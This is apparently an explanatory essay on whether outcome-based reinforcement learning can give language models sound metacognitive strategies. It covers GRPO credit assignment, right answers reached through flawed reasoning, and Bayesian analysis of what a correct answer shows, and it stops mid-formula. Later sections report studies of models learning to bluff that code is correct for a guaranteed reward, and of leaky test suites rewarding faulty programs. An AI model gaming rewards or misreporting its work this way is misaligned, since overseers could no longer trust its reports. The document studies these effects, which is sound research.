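# Whether outcome-based training can instil sound metacognitive strategies in language models

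## The question, and the terms it needs

Outcome-based training scores a language model only on its final output, such as the answer to a maths problem or a response that a judge likes. Solving problems well also takes metacognition, the psychologists' term for monitoring one's own thinking and adjusting it accordingly, such as by recognising that one does not know something, picking a method, checking the work or changing course. Researchers disagree on whether outcome-based training can produce metacognition. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a model that came to verify its work and try alternative approaches although it was rewarded only for correct answers and for following a fixed layout. Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, in *Imagining and building wise machines* (2026), argue that a model trained on its outputs may reproduce a wise person's decisions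 without the metacognition behind them.

### How developers train a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) describe the stages of its training in their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*. In pretraining, the network processes a very large body of text from the web, books and computer code, often trillions of tokens. At each position, an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters to make the token that actually came next more probable. This needs no human labels, and it produces a model that can continue almost any text but is not yet much use for a particular purpose. Developers then usually fine-tune the model on examples of the behaviour they want, such as instructions paired with good responses, sometimes with worked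 reasoning included.

In reinforcement learning, the next stage, the model writes its own responses, each response receives a number called a reward, and the algorithm makes highly rewarded responses more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare responses, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which response people will prefer. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for a method that keeps the objective used for human feedback but replaces the reward model with a verification function. For a maths problem, this is a program that compares the final answer with the known solution; for a coding task, it can run the code against tests. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes RLVR as a leading way to improve models on maths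 and code after pretraining.

Models trained in this way usually write out a chain of thought, the reasoning text that comes before the answer. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, in which the company observed self-checking, is an unusually clean case. DeepSeek skipped the fine-tuning stage and applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model. (The base model is the model before the reinforcement learning under discussion.) In a short template, DeepSeek told R1-Zero to put its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another. The reward gave equal weight to whether the answer was correct and whether the response followed this layout. No part of the reward assessed the content of the reasoning.

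R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. Both figures are for a single attempt at each problem, averaged over repeated samples. A model draws its tokens at random from the probabilities it computes, so it may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Researchers therefore also report pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model scores low with one attempt but high with a hundred, it can solve many problems that it usually gets wrong.

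### What an outcome reward depends on

R1-Zero learned through an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each question the model writes a group of separate answers, sixteen in the case of R1-Zero. Each answer gets a reward, and the algorithm compares it with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

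Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. To keep the changes small, the algorithm caps how much any single update can gain by shifting the probabilities, and a penalty helps keep the model close to a reference copy of itself.

Suppose a model makes four attempts to write 16/64 in lowest terms, earning 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one.

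| Reasoning | Final answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divides top and bottom by 16, then confirms that 4 × 16 = 64 | 1/4 | 1 | +1 |
| Strikes out the 6 in both numbers | 1/4 | 1 | +1 |
| Divides top and bottom by 8 and stops | 2/8 | 0 | −1 |
| Divides top and bottom by 16 but takes 64 ÷ 16 to be 5 | 1/5 | 0 | −1 |

Striking out matching digits is not a valid way to simplify a fraction. It turns 13/39 into 1/9 instead of 1/3. It happens to work here, so the second attempt is a false positive, meaning a correct final answer reached through flawed reasoning. That attempt receives the same advantage as the one that divided properly and checked the result.

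The advantage then applies to every token of the attempt. *FIPO* (2026) points out that GRPO gives every step equal credit, whatever the step contributed to the outcome. The multiplication check in the first row becomes more likely only because the response ended in 1/4. If the model had left the check out, the remaining tokens would have received the same +1. The valid division by 8 in the third row becomes less likely, as does the decision to stop too early. Outcome-based training therefore changes the whole chain of thought, using a score that depends only on the final answer.

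A right answer's advantage also depends on how many other answers in the group are right. When half are right, as in the table, each right answer has an advantage of 1. When only one in sixteen is right, its advantage is about 3.9, whether the model reasoned its way there or guessed. When every answer earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero, and *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) observes that learning then stalls. The model would therefore learn nothing from four attempts that all struck out the sixes.

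Process-based training also scores the steps or the quality of the reasoning. *DeepSeekMath* describes a version of GRPO in which a separate model scores each step, and each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onwards. If the scoring model worked well, the digit-striking step would lose credit even though the answer was right. For the same reason, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) measures final-answer error, which concerns wrong answers, separately from trace error, which concerns mistakes in the reasoning.

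A single model can receive both kinds of training. When DeepSeek built R1, its general-use successor to R1-Zero, it added reward models for requests that have no checkable answer. The helpfulness model scored only the final summary shown to the user, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. The harmlessness model scored the entire response, including the reasoning. Human approval, or a model's estimate of it, is thus an outcome-based reward when the judge looks only at the final output, and a process-based reward when the judge also assesses how the model reached it.

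### Monitoring, control and strategies

The standard account of metacognition comes from research on human memory. In *Metamemory*, Nelson and Narens (1990) divide cognition into two levels. The object level does the work, such as memorising a list, and the meta-level contains a model of the object level. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object level to the meta-level about how the work is going. Control is the flow in the other direction, through which the meta-level starts, continues, changes or stops the work. Control alone yields no information about the object level, so the system also needs monitoring.

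Their running example is a student preparing for an examination. She decides how well she needs to know each item, studies it, and judges how well she now knows it. If she falls short of her target, she allots more time, picks a strategy and studies the item again; otherwise she moves on. In one experiment that Nelson and Narens recount, people were told to keep studying each item until they were sure they would recall it perfectly. They recalled 49% on the test. They had monitored their learning and acted on what they found, but they stopped studying because of a badly mistaken judgement. A person or a model can therefore have a metacognitive strategy that is not sound. A sound strategy is one that reaches right answers for reasons that would carry over to relevantly similar problems.

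The loop can also be incomplete. Nelson and Narens describe one mechanism that issues commands without feedback, and another that gathers information but can't act on it. Both have plausible counterparts in language models. A model that rechecks every answer, however easy, exercises control without monitoring. A model that states low confidence and then answers exactly as it would have anyway is monitoring, but not using the result to control its answer.

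Nelson and Narens treat people's reports about their own thinking as behaviour to be explained rather than as a clear view of the mind, much as a specialist in optics might study a telescope to find out where it distorts. An inaccurate report can still matter, because the person may act on it. A chain of thought calls for similar caution. When a model writes that it will now check its work, that sentence is output, and we need further evidence to establish how, if at all, it relates to the computation that produced the answer.

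Johnson and colleagues apply the two levels to strategies. An object-level strategy produces a possible solution to the problem. A metacognitive strategy manages object-level strategies by seeking the inputs they need, choosing between strategies that conflict, and checking whether the result is plausible. One of their examples is Daphne, a world-class cardiologist. She uses an object-level strategy when she runs a risk-scoring algorithm on a patient. She uses metacognitive strategies when she realises that a junior colleague knows more about the patient's history, consults him, and considers whether his expertise fits this case.

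The division between object-level and metacognitive work in a language model is easiest to see when someone has built it in by hand. *Before you ‹think›, monitor* (Oh, 2025) does this with a sequence of prompts for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. The first prompt has the model rate a problem's difficulty without solving it. Further prompts have it choose one of twenty strategies, carry that strategy out, and score the solution on four criteria, including whether the calculation is consistent and whether it answers the question. If the average score is below 0.85, the cycle begins again, up to a limit of three. Carrying out the chosen strategy is the object-level part, and the other steps are metacognitive. On 659 school-level arithmetic problems, this method got 75.4% right, against 68.4% for a method in which the model only criticises and revises its own attempts. The result comes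 from one run of one model, which took the metacognitive steps because the prompts told it to, not because it had learned to take them unasked.

R1-Zero had no such script. In one transcript, it squares both sides of an equation with nested square roots, rearranges, and then stops with "Wait, wait" to go back over the problem step by step. Squaring both sides is an object-level move, and stopping to re-examine it has at least the outward form of a metacognitive one.

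The machine-learning literature applies the word "metacognition" far more loosely than this. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field and finds no clear definition and no consensus. Many papers use the term for any procedure in which a model reflects on its output and revises it. Others use it for a model's ability to evaluate its competence from its internal representations, or for its internal belief that it knows a claim, whether or not the claim is true. One much stricter definition in the survey requires a model to keep up its performance by changing strategy when the constraints of the task change. Failing to change must have been harmful in that case, and the model must leave observable signs of the change. Johnson and colleagues are fairly permissive, since they count ordinary chain-of-thought prompting as metacognitive because the model interprets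 its own reasoning and uses the interpretation. A finding that a model "has metacognition" may therefore concern a confidence score, a written reflection or an actual change of method, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

### The argument for doubt

Johnson and colleagues are cognitive scientists and computer scientists writing in the journal *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, and their larger subject is wisdom, in particular the handling of problems that have no agreed method of solution. They grant that current models have rudimentary metacognition. Models can, for instance, sort maths problems by the procedure needed to solve them and, on easier problems, tell whether a step went in the right direction. The doubt concerns whether the usual training can take models much further. They introduce it through an analogy with human evolution and follow it with proposals for rewarding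 the strategy together with the output, but the reasoning in between is short and can stand alone:

1. In typical training, the loss (the quantity that the algorithm minimises) is defined over the model's outputs and not over its reasoning.
2. Minimising such a loss may still select, indirectly, for sound decision-making strategies.
3. Many of the best models are so opaque that it is difficult to determine which strategies the training selected, and an output may please a human judge for the wrong reasons.
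4. So a model may emulate the decisions of a wise human without being metacognitively wise.

The premise about the loss is empirical, and one can check it for a given model by looking at how its developers computed the reward. It holds for R1-Zero but not for a model whose reward includes scores for each step. The word "reasoning" needs care, because a chain of thought is also text that the model outputs. With an answer-only reward, the premise holds in the sense that the fraction example illustrates, where the chain of thought changes during training but never receives a score.

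Indirect selection is also an empirical matter, and the premise about it is a concession to the other side. Across a large and varied set of fractions, striking out digits would nearly always fail and dividing by a common factor would nearly always succeed, so training that rewards only right answers would indirectly come to favour division. Only theory and experiment can show how far the same holds for metacognitive strategies on the problems that developers train on.

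Opacity limits what an observer can find out, but it depends on both the models and the tools researchers currently have for examining them, so this premise could become less true as the tools improve. The remark about pleasing a judge applies most directly to training on human approval, but an automatic check does not remove the difficulty, because a program that compares answers also accepts the digit-striker's 1/4.

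The conclusion also rests on a conceptual claim that Johnson and colleagues make later, when they discuss how to test for wisdom. They say that wisdom is about the reasoning behind the choice of strategy, so a test has to judge the process as well as the outcome. No experiment could establish this claim, because it determines what counts as metacognitive wisdom. Someone who thought that wisdom is simply deciding well across a wide enough range of situations could accept all three premises and still reject the conclusion.

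The conclusion as numbered above is also weaker than the original wording, in which such a system "would often emulate the decisions of a wise human" but would not itself be metacognitively wise. Concluding that the system may not be wise requires only that the same good decisions can come from more than one process. Concluding that it would not be wise also requires the empirical claim that outcome-based training selects unsound strategies, which remains open because those strategies are difficult to identify.

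Johnson and colleagues also raise the possibility that the architecture of current models limits their metacognition, whatever the loss. These models generate one token after another, each from the text so far, with no feedback from later layers of the network to earlier ones and no explicit planning. The researchers suggest that perhaps no amount of training will bring such an architecture to human-level metacognition, just as no amount of exposure to language will get a squirrel to talk. If so, developers would have to change the prompting or the architecture as well as what the reward covers.

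## Sound reasoning and lucky answers

One premise of the argument for doubt is that a bad process can produce a right answer. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) give a clear example in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, from a small model that they trained with rewards for right answers only. In the problem, each round reflects a point in the x-axis, moves it up 2 units and then reflects it in the y-axis. After six rounds the point is at (−7, −1), and the model has to work out where it started. Undoing six rounds takes eighteen moves, but the model counted each move as a round and stopped after six moves, having undone only two rounds. Its answer of (−7, −1) was still right, because every two rounds return a point to where it was. With five rounds, the same method would have given (−7, 1) instead of the correct answer, (7, 3).

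### Four things that can come apart

A correct answer matches the truth. In a valid written derivation, every step follows from the problem and the steps before it. A reliable strategy is a method that would give right answers across relevantly similar problems. The strategy actually used is whatever computation produced the answer on this occasion, and it may differ from the one that the model wrote down. The fraction 16/64, which striking out the sixes happens to reduce correctly to 1/4, shows how these four can separate:

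| What the model does | Answer | Written derivation | Strategy actually used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes out the sixes and writes that it did so | Correct | Invalid | Unreliable, and visible in the text |
| Recalls 1/4 from its training data and writes out a division | Correct | Valid | Unreliable on new fractions, and hidden |
| Divides by 16 but takes 64 ÷ 16 to be 5 | Wrong | Invalid | Reliable apart from the slip, and visible |
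| Recites a worked division from its training data, then enters 1/5 | Wrong | Valid | Unreliable on new fractions, and hidden |

Recall is hardest to detect when the model remembers the answer and then writes out a division, because the answer and the division are both correct. Only testing the model on an unfamiliar fraction would show that it had relied on recall.

A model can also have a reliable strategy but not use it. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, had 24 models write proofs in a simple formal logic. The models often wrote steps that they rejected as invalid when shown the same steps in isolation. They could recognise the mistakes but did not apply that ability while writing the proofs.

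Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, measured the gap between answers and derivations on artificial school-level word problems, where a program can check every step. They trained very small models to imitate worked solutions. In one experiment they scrambled the opening of every training solution into a meaningless jumble. The resulting model never wrote a derivation that passed the check, but it solved 98.5% of the longest problems in its training range, against 98.8% for a model that learned from intact solutions. (The rest of each solution was still readable, so the text could be useful to the model without being valid as a whole.)

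The model that learned from intact solutions more often reached right answers through invalid derivations when problems were longer than those in its training data. On problems needing 15 operations, the most in that data, 0.5% of its right answers came with invalid derivations, compared with 31.6% at 23 operations. About half of those invalid derivations had no errors in arithmetic or form and were invalid only because a step used the wrong quantity. For example, a step might add the number of manatees in a marsh instead of the number of glands in a manatee and still reach the right total because both numbers are 21. False positives can therefore arise even when a model learns only from valid examples, without any reward.

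### Luck in answers and in decisions

Philosophers discuss such cases as epistemic luck. In Bertrand Russell's example, a man looks at a stopped clock at the one moment when it shows the right time. His belief about the time is true, but he doesn't know the time. Edmund Gettier argued in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963) that even good reasons don't rule out luck. In one of his cases, Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. Smith gets the job instead and, unknown to him, also has ten coins in his pocket, so his conclusion is true by luck.

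Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, found something close to a Gettier case. A physics question asked how a mute on a violin's bridge affects the instrument, including whether a particular resonance frequency goes up or down. The model answered "down" on the grounds that the amplitude falls. Amplitude was the wrong quantity to consider, but the answer was correct because the mute's added mass lowers the frequency.

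According to reliabilism, a theory that Alvin Goldman developed in the 1970s, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. One right answer cannot establish that tendency, just as one correct reading cannot show that a clock is running. Reliability also depends on which cases count. Striking out the shared digit correctly simplifies 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98, so it would be perfectly reliable on a test made up of those four fractions. A sound strategy therefore has to carry over to relevantly similar problems, and a claim that a model reasons soundly is incomplete until one says which problems those are.

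A model's decisions about its own reasoning can also be right by luck. If a model always stops at its first solution, it makes the right decision whenever that solution is correct. If it declines every question on some subject, it is right to decline the ones it would have got wrong, even though it never assessed whether it could answer them.

A model's check of its answer can also succeed by luck. Mang and colleagues trained a second model with a reward for its reasoning, and it solved the reflection problem properly by noticing that two rounds cancel out. It then tested its answer by running the process forwards. In the third round it wrote (7, 1) instead of (7, 3), and in the fourth it wrote (−7, −1), which does not follow from (7, 1). The two errors cancelled, so the sequence ended at the expected point and the model declared its solution confirmed. The solution was correct, but a check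 containing such errors might also have passed a wrong one.

A model can also be confident in a correct answer while giving bad reasons for it. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) tested open models on the Spanish examination for medical specialists and asked them to justify accepting or rejecting each option. Between 13% and 38% of correct answers, depending on the model, came with a bad reason for rejecting at least one wrong option. These figures are inflated because the judge model that graded the reasons sometimes misread negatively worded options. The models were no less confident in these answers than in correct answers with good reasons throughout. A score that compares confidence only with correctness would treat that confidence as well placed. A model should be credited with sound monitoring only if its confidence, or its decision to stop or check, changes with the quality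 of its reasoning.

### How much a right answer shows

The strength of the evidence depends on how often bad reasoning succeeds. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, provide a convenient notation. Let p be the share of a model's attempts that reason soundly, α the share of sound attempts that reach the right answer, and β the share of unsound attempts that do so. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an attempt was sound, given that its answer was right, is:

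P(sound | right) = pα ÷ (pα + (1 − p)β)

Suppose that a model makes 1,000 attempts, with p = 0.2 and α = 0.9. It then makes 200 sound attempts, of which 180 succeed. The other 800 are unsound, and β determines how many of them succeed:

| | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Sound attempts with right answers | 180 | 180 |
| Unsound attempts with right answers | 80 | 400 |
| All right answers | 260 | 580 |
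| Probability that a right answer was soundly reasoned | 0.69 | 0.31 |

Raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 more than doubles the model's score, from 26% to 58%, without improving its reasoning. A right answer is still some evidence of sound reasoning in both columns, since it raises the probability of sound reasoning above the starting value of 0.2. This holds whenever α is greater than β, but if the two were equal, a right answer would be no evidence of sound reasoning.

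Right answers to several different problems are stronger evidence if the model uses the same strategy throughout. If 0.2 is now the initial probability that this strategy is sound, five right answers in a row raise it to 0.83, even with β at 0.5. But the calculation treats the five successes as independent, which they would not be if the model had memorised the whole test.

If a model makes 64 attempts at a single problem, and each uses unsound reasoning but has a 5% chance of reaching the right answer, there is a 96% chance that at least one will be right. A high pass@k can therefore come from bad reasoning and many tries.

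Guessable answers raise β. *ReasoningFlow* (2026), an analysis of how the steps in a chain of thought depend on one another, compares multiple-choice science questions with AIME problems, whose answers are whole numbers up to 999. A model that writes down a molecule's structure incorrectly can still pick the right option from a short list, whereas a mistake on an AIME problem is less likely to lead to the right answer. Free-form answers can also be easy to guess. In the word problems that Puduppully and colleagues used, all arithmetic is modulo 23 and multiplying by zero gives zero, so a program that always answers "0" is right about 15% of the time.

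The numbers in a question can also let a common error produce the right answer, as when cancelling the 6s in 16/64 gives 1/4. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (2026), a paper on AI tutors that assess students' work, recommends that question writers test known errors on the numbers they choose and change the numbers if an error gives the right answer.

Memorised answers raise β even where guessing would almost never succeed. If a problem and its answer appeared in a model's pretraining data, the model can produce the answer after any derivation, sound or not.

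### The "Miracle Steps" study

Mang and colleagues set out to explain how models reach right answers through bad reasoning. They used the outcome-trained model from the reflection example, which has 4 billion parameters. They collected four solutions to each of 170 problems from mathematics competitions and similar tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, drafted a list of the ways in which solutions went wrong, and four human annotators judged the solutions and refined the list. They ended with six kinds of false positive:

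| Kind | What happens | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected operational preconditions | The model divides by x without checking that x is not zero, and it turns out not to be | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | An invalid method happens to give the right number, as when the model strikes out the sixes in 16/64 | 22 |
| Inductive overgeneralisation | The model tests a few cases and declares a rule that happens to be true | 21 |
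| Miracle steps | After confused or invalid steps, the right result appears with no derivation | 21 |
| Unverified assumptions | The model assumes that a triangle is equilateral, and the case in question is | 18 |
| Outcome irrelevance | The model finds x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

A solution can contain more than one kind of flaw, and some kinds involve much more luck than others. Dividing by x without checking for zero is careless, but it is often a step in a method that works on most similar problems. Numerical coincidences and miracle steps, which make up 43 of the 131 entries, are more serious because the written argument gives the answer little or no support.

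To investigate the miracle steps, the researchers made the model give a final answer without reasoning first. They used beam search, a procedure that keeps the most probable candidates as the text grows, and looked for the right answer among the top 64. They found it for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the test. Sixty-four random guesses would include the right answer to an AIME problem about 6% of the time. The right answer was among the 64 candidates for 83% of the problems on which the model had produced miracle steps, compared with 63% for the other kinds of false positive.

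Mang and colleagues consider memorisation from pretraining a likely contributor. They argue that the problems are too hard for the model to solve at a glance and have too many possible answers for it to guess, though they acknowledge that the link is only a correlation. However, one candidate list they print, for a problem whose answer is 809, includes 807, 808 and 810, which looks more like a rough calculation inside the network than a remembered answer. Either way, the model had some access to the answer that did not come from its written derivation, and an outcome reward would reinforce an attempt that used it.

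Larger models had the same weakness in 2025. The researchers picked 32 questions that their small model had answered correctly at least once, but never with sound reasoning, and gave them to four leading models. Human annotators found false positives in 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude Sonnet 4's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. The o4-mini figure may be too high, because the model wrote so little that its reasoning was hard to assess. The questions were chosen because they were prone to false positives, so these rates do not measure how often the models were lucky in general.

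In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested the outcome-trained models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B on a broader sample of competition problems. The models gave right answers to 117 of 146 problems, but graduate students in mathematics accepted the reasoning behind only 49.6% of those answers. On problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the models gave 13 right answers but no sound solutions.

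Newer models do much better, at least by a more lenient standard. Yeadon and colleagues collected 237 solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to hard physics questions that were not multiple-choice. Of the 154 solutions with right answers, 130 contained no error. In eight of the other 24, the model abandoned the path containing the error or repaired the error before concluding. In seven, the error concerned a side claim, and in another seven it was a slip in calculation that did not affect the conclusion. The argument for the answer failed in only two, one of which was the violin case.

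Of the 237 solutions, 130 had no errors, so p in the formula is 0.55. All 130 had right answers, so α is 1. Of the 107 solutions with an error, 24 had right answers, so β is 0.22. The probability that a right answer came from an error-free solution is therefore 0.84. It rises to 0.99 if only a failure of the main argument counts as unsound.

Different grading standards also explain some of the gap from the 2025 results. Guo and colleagues rejected solutions with logical gaps or unjustified conclusions, while Yeadon and colleagues did not count an omitted proof or a plausible but unsupported claim as an error. The newer figures may also make the reasoning look somewhat sounder than it is, because the people and models who labelled the solutions could see the reference answers, and a right answer can make flawed reasoning harder to spot. In *Catching The Correct Answer Trap*, AI tutors detected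 flawed student reasoning 93.5% of the time when the student's answer was wrong and 83% of the time when it was right.

*Reasoning Jury* (2026) supports the same conclusion as the physics results. A panel of models examined the open model nemotron-3-super's solutions to problems from the 2026 AIME, and found an average of 0.17 fatal defects in solutions with right answers and 2.31 in solutions with wrong answers. On problems of this type, a right answer from a recent model is therefore fairly good evidence that its written argument is sound. None of these studies directly observed the strategy the model used to produce the text.

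### When the output is a proof

Machine-checked proofs remove one source of luck, which is reaching a correct answer through an invalid step. Mathematicians can write definitions, theorems and proofs in the programming language Lean, and its core program checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier results. Training that rewards a model for proofs that Lean accepts is still outcome-based, because the reward depends only on the final output, but that output is the whole derivation. A model could not get the reward by striking out the sixes, because Lean would reject that step.

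In the notation above, with "valid" in place of "sound", β is close to zero. Even if only one in 1,000 of a model's proofs were valid, and Lean accepted one invalid proof in a million, 99.9% of the accepted proofs would be valid.

The proof must also prove the right statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks correct but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number. Lean will accept that statement as well formed, though it will never accept a proof of it. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 290 of them with Lean code. In around 38 of those, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper presents a proof of a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary, so Lean has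 not checked the main result.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, has passed both tests. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with the company's model Claude and released it in November 2026 as about 17 million lines of Lean. According to Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026), two organisations that support Lean and its mathematical library confirmed that the formal statement matches the hypothesis and that the code proves it. Several independent checkers accepted the proof, so a bug in one of them is less likely to have let an error through.

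The check verifies the derivation but doesn't show how anyone found it. Exactly the same file could result from choosing a promising approach, noticing when it was failing and changing course, or from blindly trying variations until Lean accepted one. The library also contains unnecessary material, and Alpöge published no conventional paper that fully explains the argument. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has prepared a provisional 265-page guide with the help of several AI models, but explaining the argument would not by itself show how the search was done.

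Information about the search comes mainly from Alpöge. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that he guided the work from a simpler mathematical setting to one where two ideas might combine, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. He also acknowledged that Claude surpassed him in the final stages. On this account, he did some of the metacognitive work, such as deciding where to begin and when to move on, but the 17 million lines do not record how he and Claude divided it.

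## When rewarding right answers favours sound reasoning

A chain of thought can contain hundreds of decisions, such as which method to try, whether to check a result and when to stop. Outcome-based training gives the whole chain one reward, which leaves the problem of working out which decisions led to it. Researchers call this problem credit assignment. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, point out that clinical trials have the same structure, because doctors see how a patient fares only after a complete course of treatment. One recovery doesn't show which drug helped, but comparing many patients who took different combinations might.

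GRPO also works by comparing attempts. When a single attempt succeeds, GRPO reinforces a pointless remark in it as much as the step that solved the problem. But over many attempts, the remark should appear about as often in failures as in successes, so the reinforcement and the penalties should roughly cancel. A helpful step should appear more often in successes, so training should favour it. The effect of training therefore depends on how often sound reasoning succeeds and on the alternatives it is compared with.

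### Why sound reasoning gains on average

Wen and colleagues proved a theorem about GRPO with rewards of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. An attempt is sound if its chain of thought is accurate and complete. In the theorem, p is the share of attempts that are sound, and α and β are the success rates of sound and unsound attempts. The theorem assumes that α is greater than β, that the group of attempts contains both right and wrong answers, and that the group is large enough for the average and standard deviation of its rewards to settle at their expected values.

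The expected reward is α for a sound attempt and β for an unsound one, so the group's average reward is:

μ = pα + (1 − p)β

Because every reward is either 0 or 1, the standard deviation is σ = √(μ(1 − μ)). Subtracting the average from each expected reward and dividing by σ gives the expected advantages:

sound attempts: (α − μ) ÷ σ = (1 − p)(α − β) ÷ σ

unsound attempts: (β − μ) ÷ σ = −p(α − β) ÷ σ

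When α is greater than β, sound attempts have a positive expected advantage and unsound attempts have a negative one. On average, an update then makes sound reasoning more likely, even if the model rarely reasons soundly at first.

With p = 0.2, α = 0.9 and β = 0.1, μ is 0.26 and σ is about 0.44. The expected advantage is about +1.46 for sound attempts and −0.36 for unsound ones. No single attempt receives either figure, because they are averages over successes and failures. In 1,000 attempts, the individual advantages would be:

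| | Attempts | Advantage of each |
|---|---|---|
| Sound, right answer | 180 | +1.69 |
| Sound, wrong answer | 20 | −0.59 |
| Unsound, right answer | 80 | +1.69 |
| Unsound, wrong answer | 720 | −0.59 |

Training reinforces a lucky success exactly as strongly as a sound one, and 80 of the 260 successes here are lucky. It also discourages the 20 sound attempts that ended in a slip. Unsound reasoning loses ground only because its 720 failures outweigh its 80 successes. (*Beyond Correctness*, a 2025 paper titled *Beyond Correctness*, filters out training attempts whose outcome and reasoning quality disagree.)

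If β rises to 0.5, the expected advantages shrink to +0.65 and −0.16. So when answers are easier to guess, training favours sound reasoning less strongly, and a right answer is weaker evidence of it. Wen and colleagues expect α to rise and β to fall during training, which would widen the gap, but they do not prove that this happens. They also note that the theorem covers only the problems in the training set. A strategy is sound only if it also works on similar problems, so the theorem alone cannot show that training produces sound strategies.

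### A shortcut that pays better

Wen and colleagues acknowledge that α may not always exceed β. A model may have picked up a bias in pretraining that happens to give right answers, which training would then reinforce. But training can also reinforce a bad strategy even when α does exceed β, because β is an average over every kind of unsound reasoning.

As an illustration, suppose that most of the fractions in a training set happen to simplify correctly when the model strikes out a shared digit. The model divides properly in 20% of its attempts but sometimes slips. It strikes out digits in 10%, and in the rest it does something hopeless:

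| Reasoning | Share of attempts | Success rate | Expected advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound division | 20% | 0.9 | +1.40 |
| Striking out digits | 10% | 0.95 | +1.51 |
| Other unsound reasoning | 70% | 0 | −0.62 |

Across all the unsound attempts, β is 0.12, far below α, so the theorem applies, and unsound reasoning as a whole has a negative expected advantage of −0.35. Yet training reinforces digit-striking, and reinforces it more strongly per response than it does sound division.

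The situation gets worse if training removes the hopeless attempts. Suppose only division and digit-striking remain, with division twice as common. The average reward is now 0.92, so division has an expected advantage of −0.06 and digit-striking +0.12. Digit-striking is the only unsound reasoning left, so β rises to 0.95 and the theorem's assumption fails. Wen and colleagues conclude that sound reasoning becomes steadily more common, but this requires α to stay above β throughout training. A more varied set of fractions would restore the assumption by making digit-striking fail.

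Training on code can also reward faulty programs. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined a test suite that let some of them through, and found that 8.82% of the attempts the suite rewarded were false positives, meaning that they passed the suite but failed stricter tests. An audit confirmed that nearly half of these false positives were wrong code; others had failed for reasons such as a defective test or a timeout.

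In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) make a shortcut compete directly with honest work. In one task, a model sees a Python function and has to say whether it is correct. The answer "correct" earns a fixed reward without being checked. The answer "buggy" must come with an input on which the function fails, and is rewarded only if a program confirms the failure. When the function is buggy, a model that bluffs by answering "correct" is therefore always rewarded, while one that honestly tries to find a failing input is rewarded only some of the time.

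Bottman and Oblomkov predicted that the answer with the higher average payment would win. They divided the average payment for an attempt, given the model's success rate before training, by the guaranteed payment. In seven conditions covering logic puzzles, code and school maths, no run with a ratio above 1 ended with the guaranteed payment taking over. (In the maths condition, the model received that payment for saying "I don't know".)

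Below 1, attempts could still prevail over bluffing if the model improved quickly enough. In four runs on logic puzzles with a ratio of 0.95, the share of honest answers first fell to between 6% and 48%. Meanwhile, the success rate of the model's attempts rose from 0.77 to about 0.86, and the share of honest answers recovered to between 68% and 85%. Four control runs rewarded attempts at random, with the same average reward at the start but nothing extra for improvement, and bluffing became dominant in all of them. In the fractions example, division could likewise survive if practice made it more reliable than digit-striking before division became rare.

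In the models that ended up bluffing on the easier logic puzzles, a simple classifier fitted to the internal activations before training could still separate the two kinds of puzzle afterwards. Training had changed what the models reported but had not removed the information they needed to answer honestly.

### The advantage of a single step

Wen and colleagues' theorem treats each whole chain of thought as either sound or unsound. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, analyse the steps within a chain. In their simplified setting, a language model has a fixed set of skills and picks one at each step to produce the next token. Training can change how often it picks each skill, but not the skills themselves. A program checks only the final output, and the model learns only from attempts that pass.

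They define the task-advantage ratio of a skill at a given step as:

ρ = P(success if the model picks the skill) ÷ P(success if it does not)

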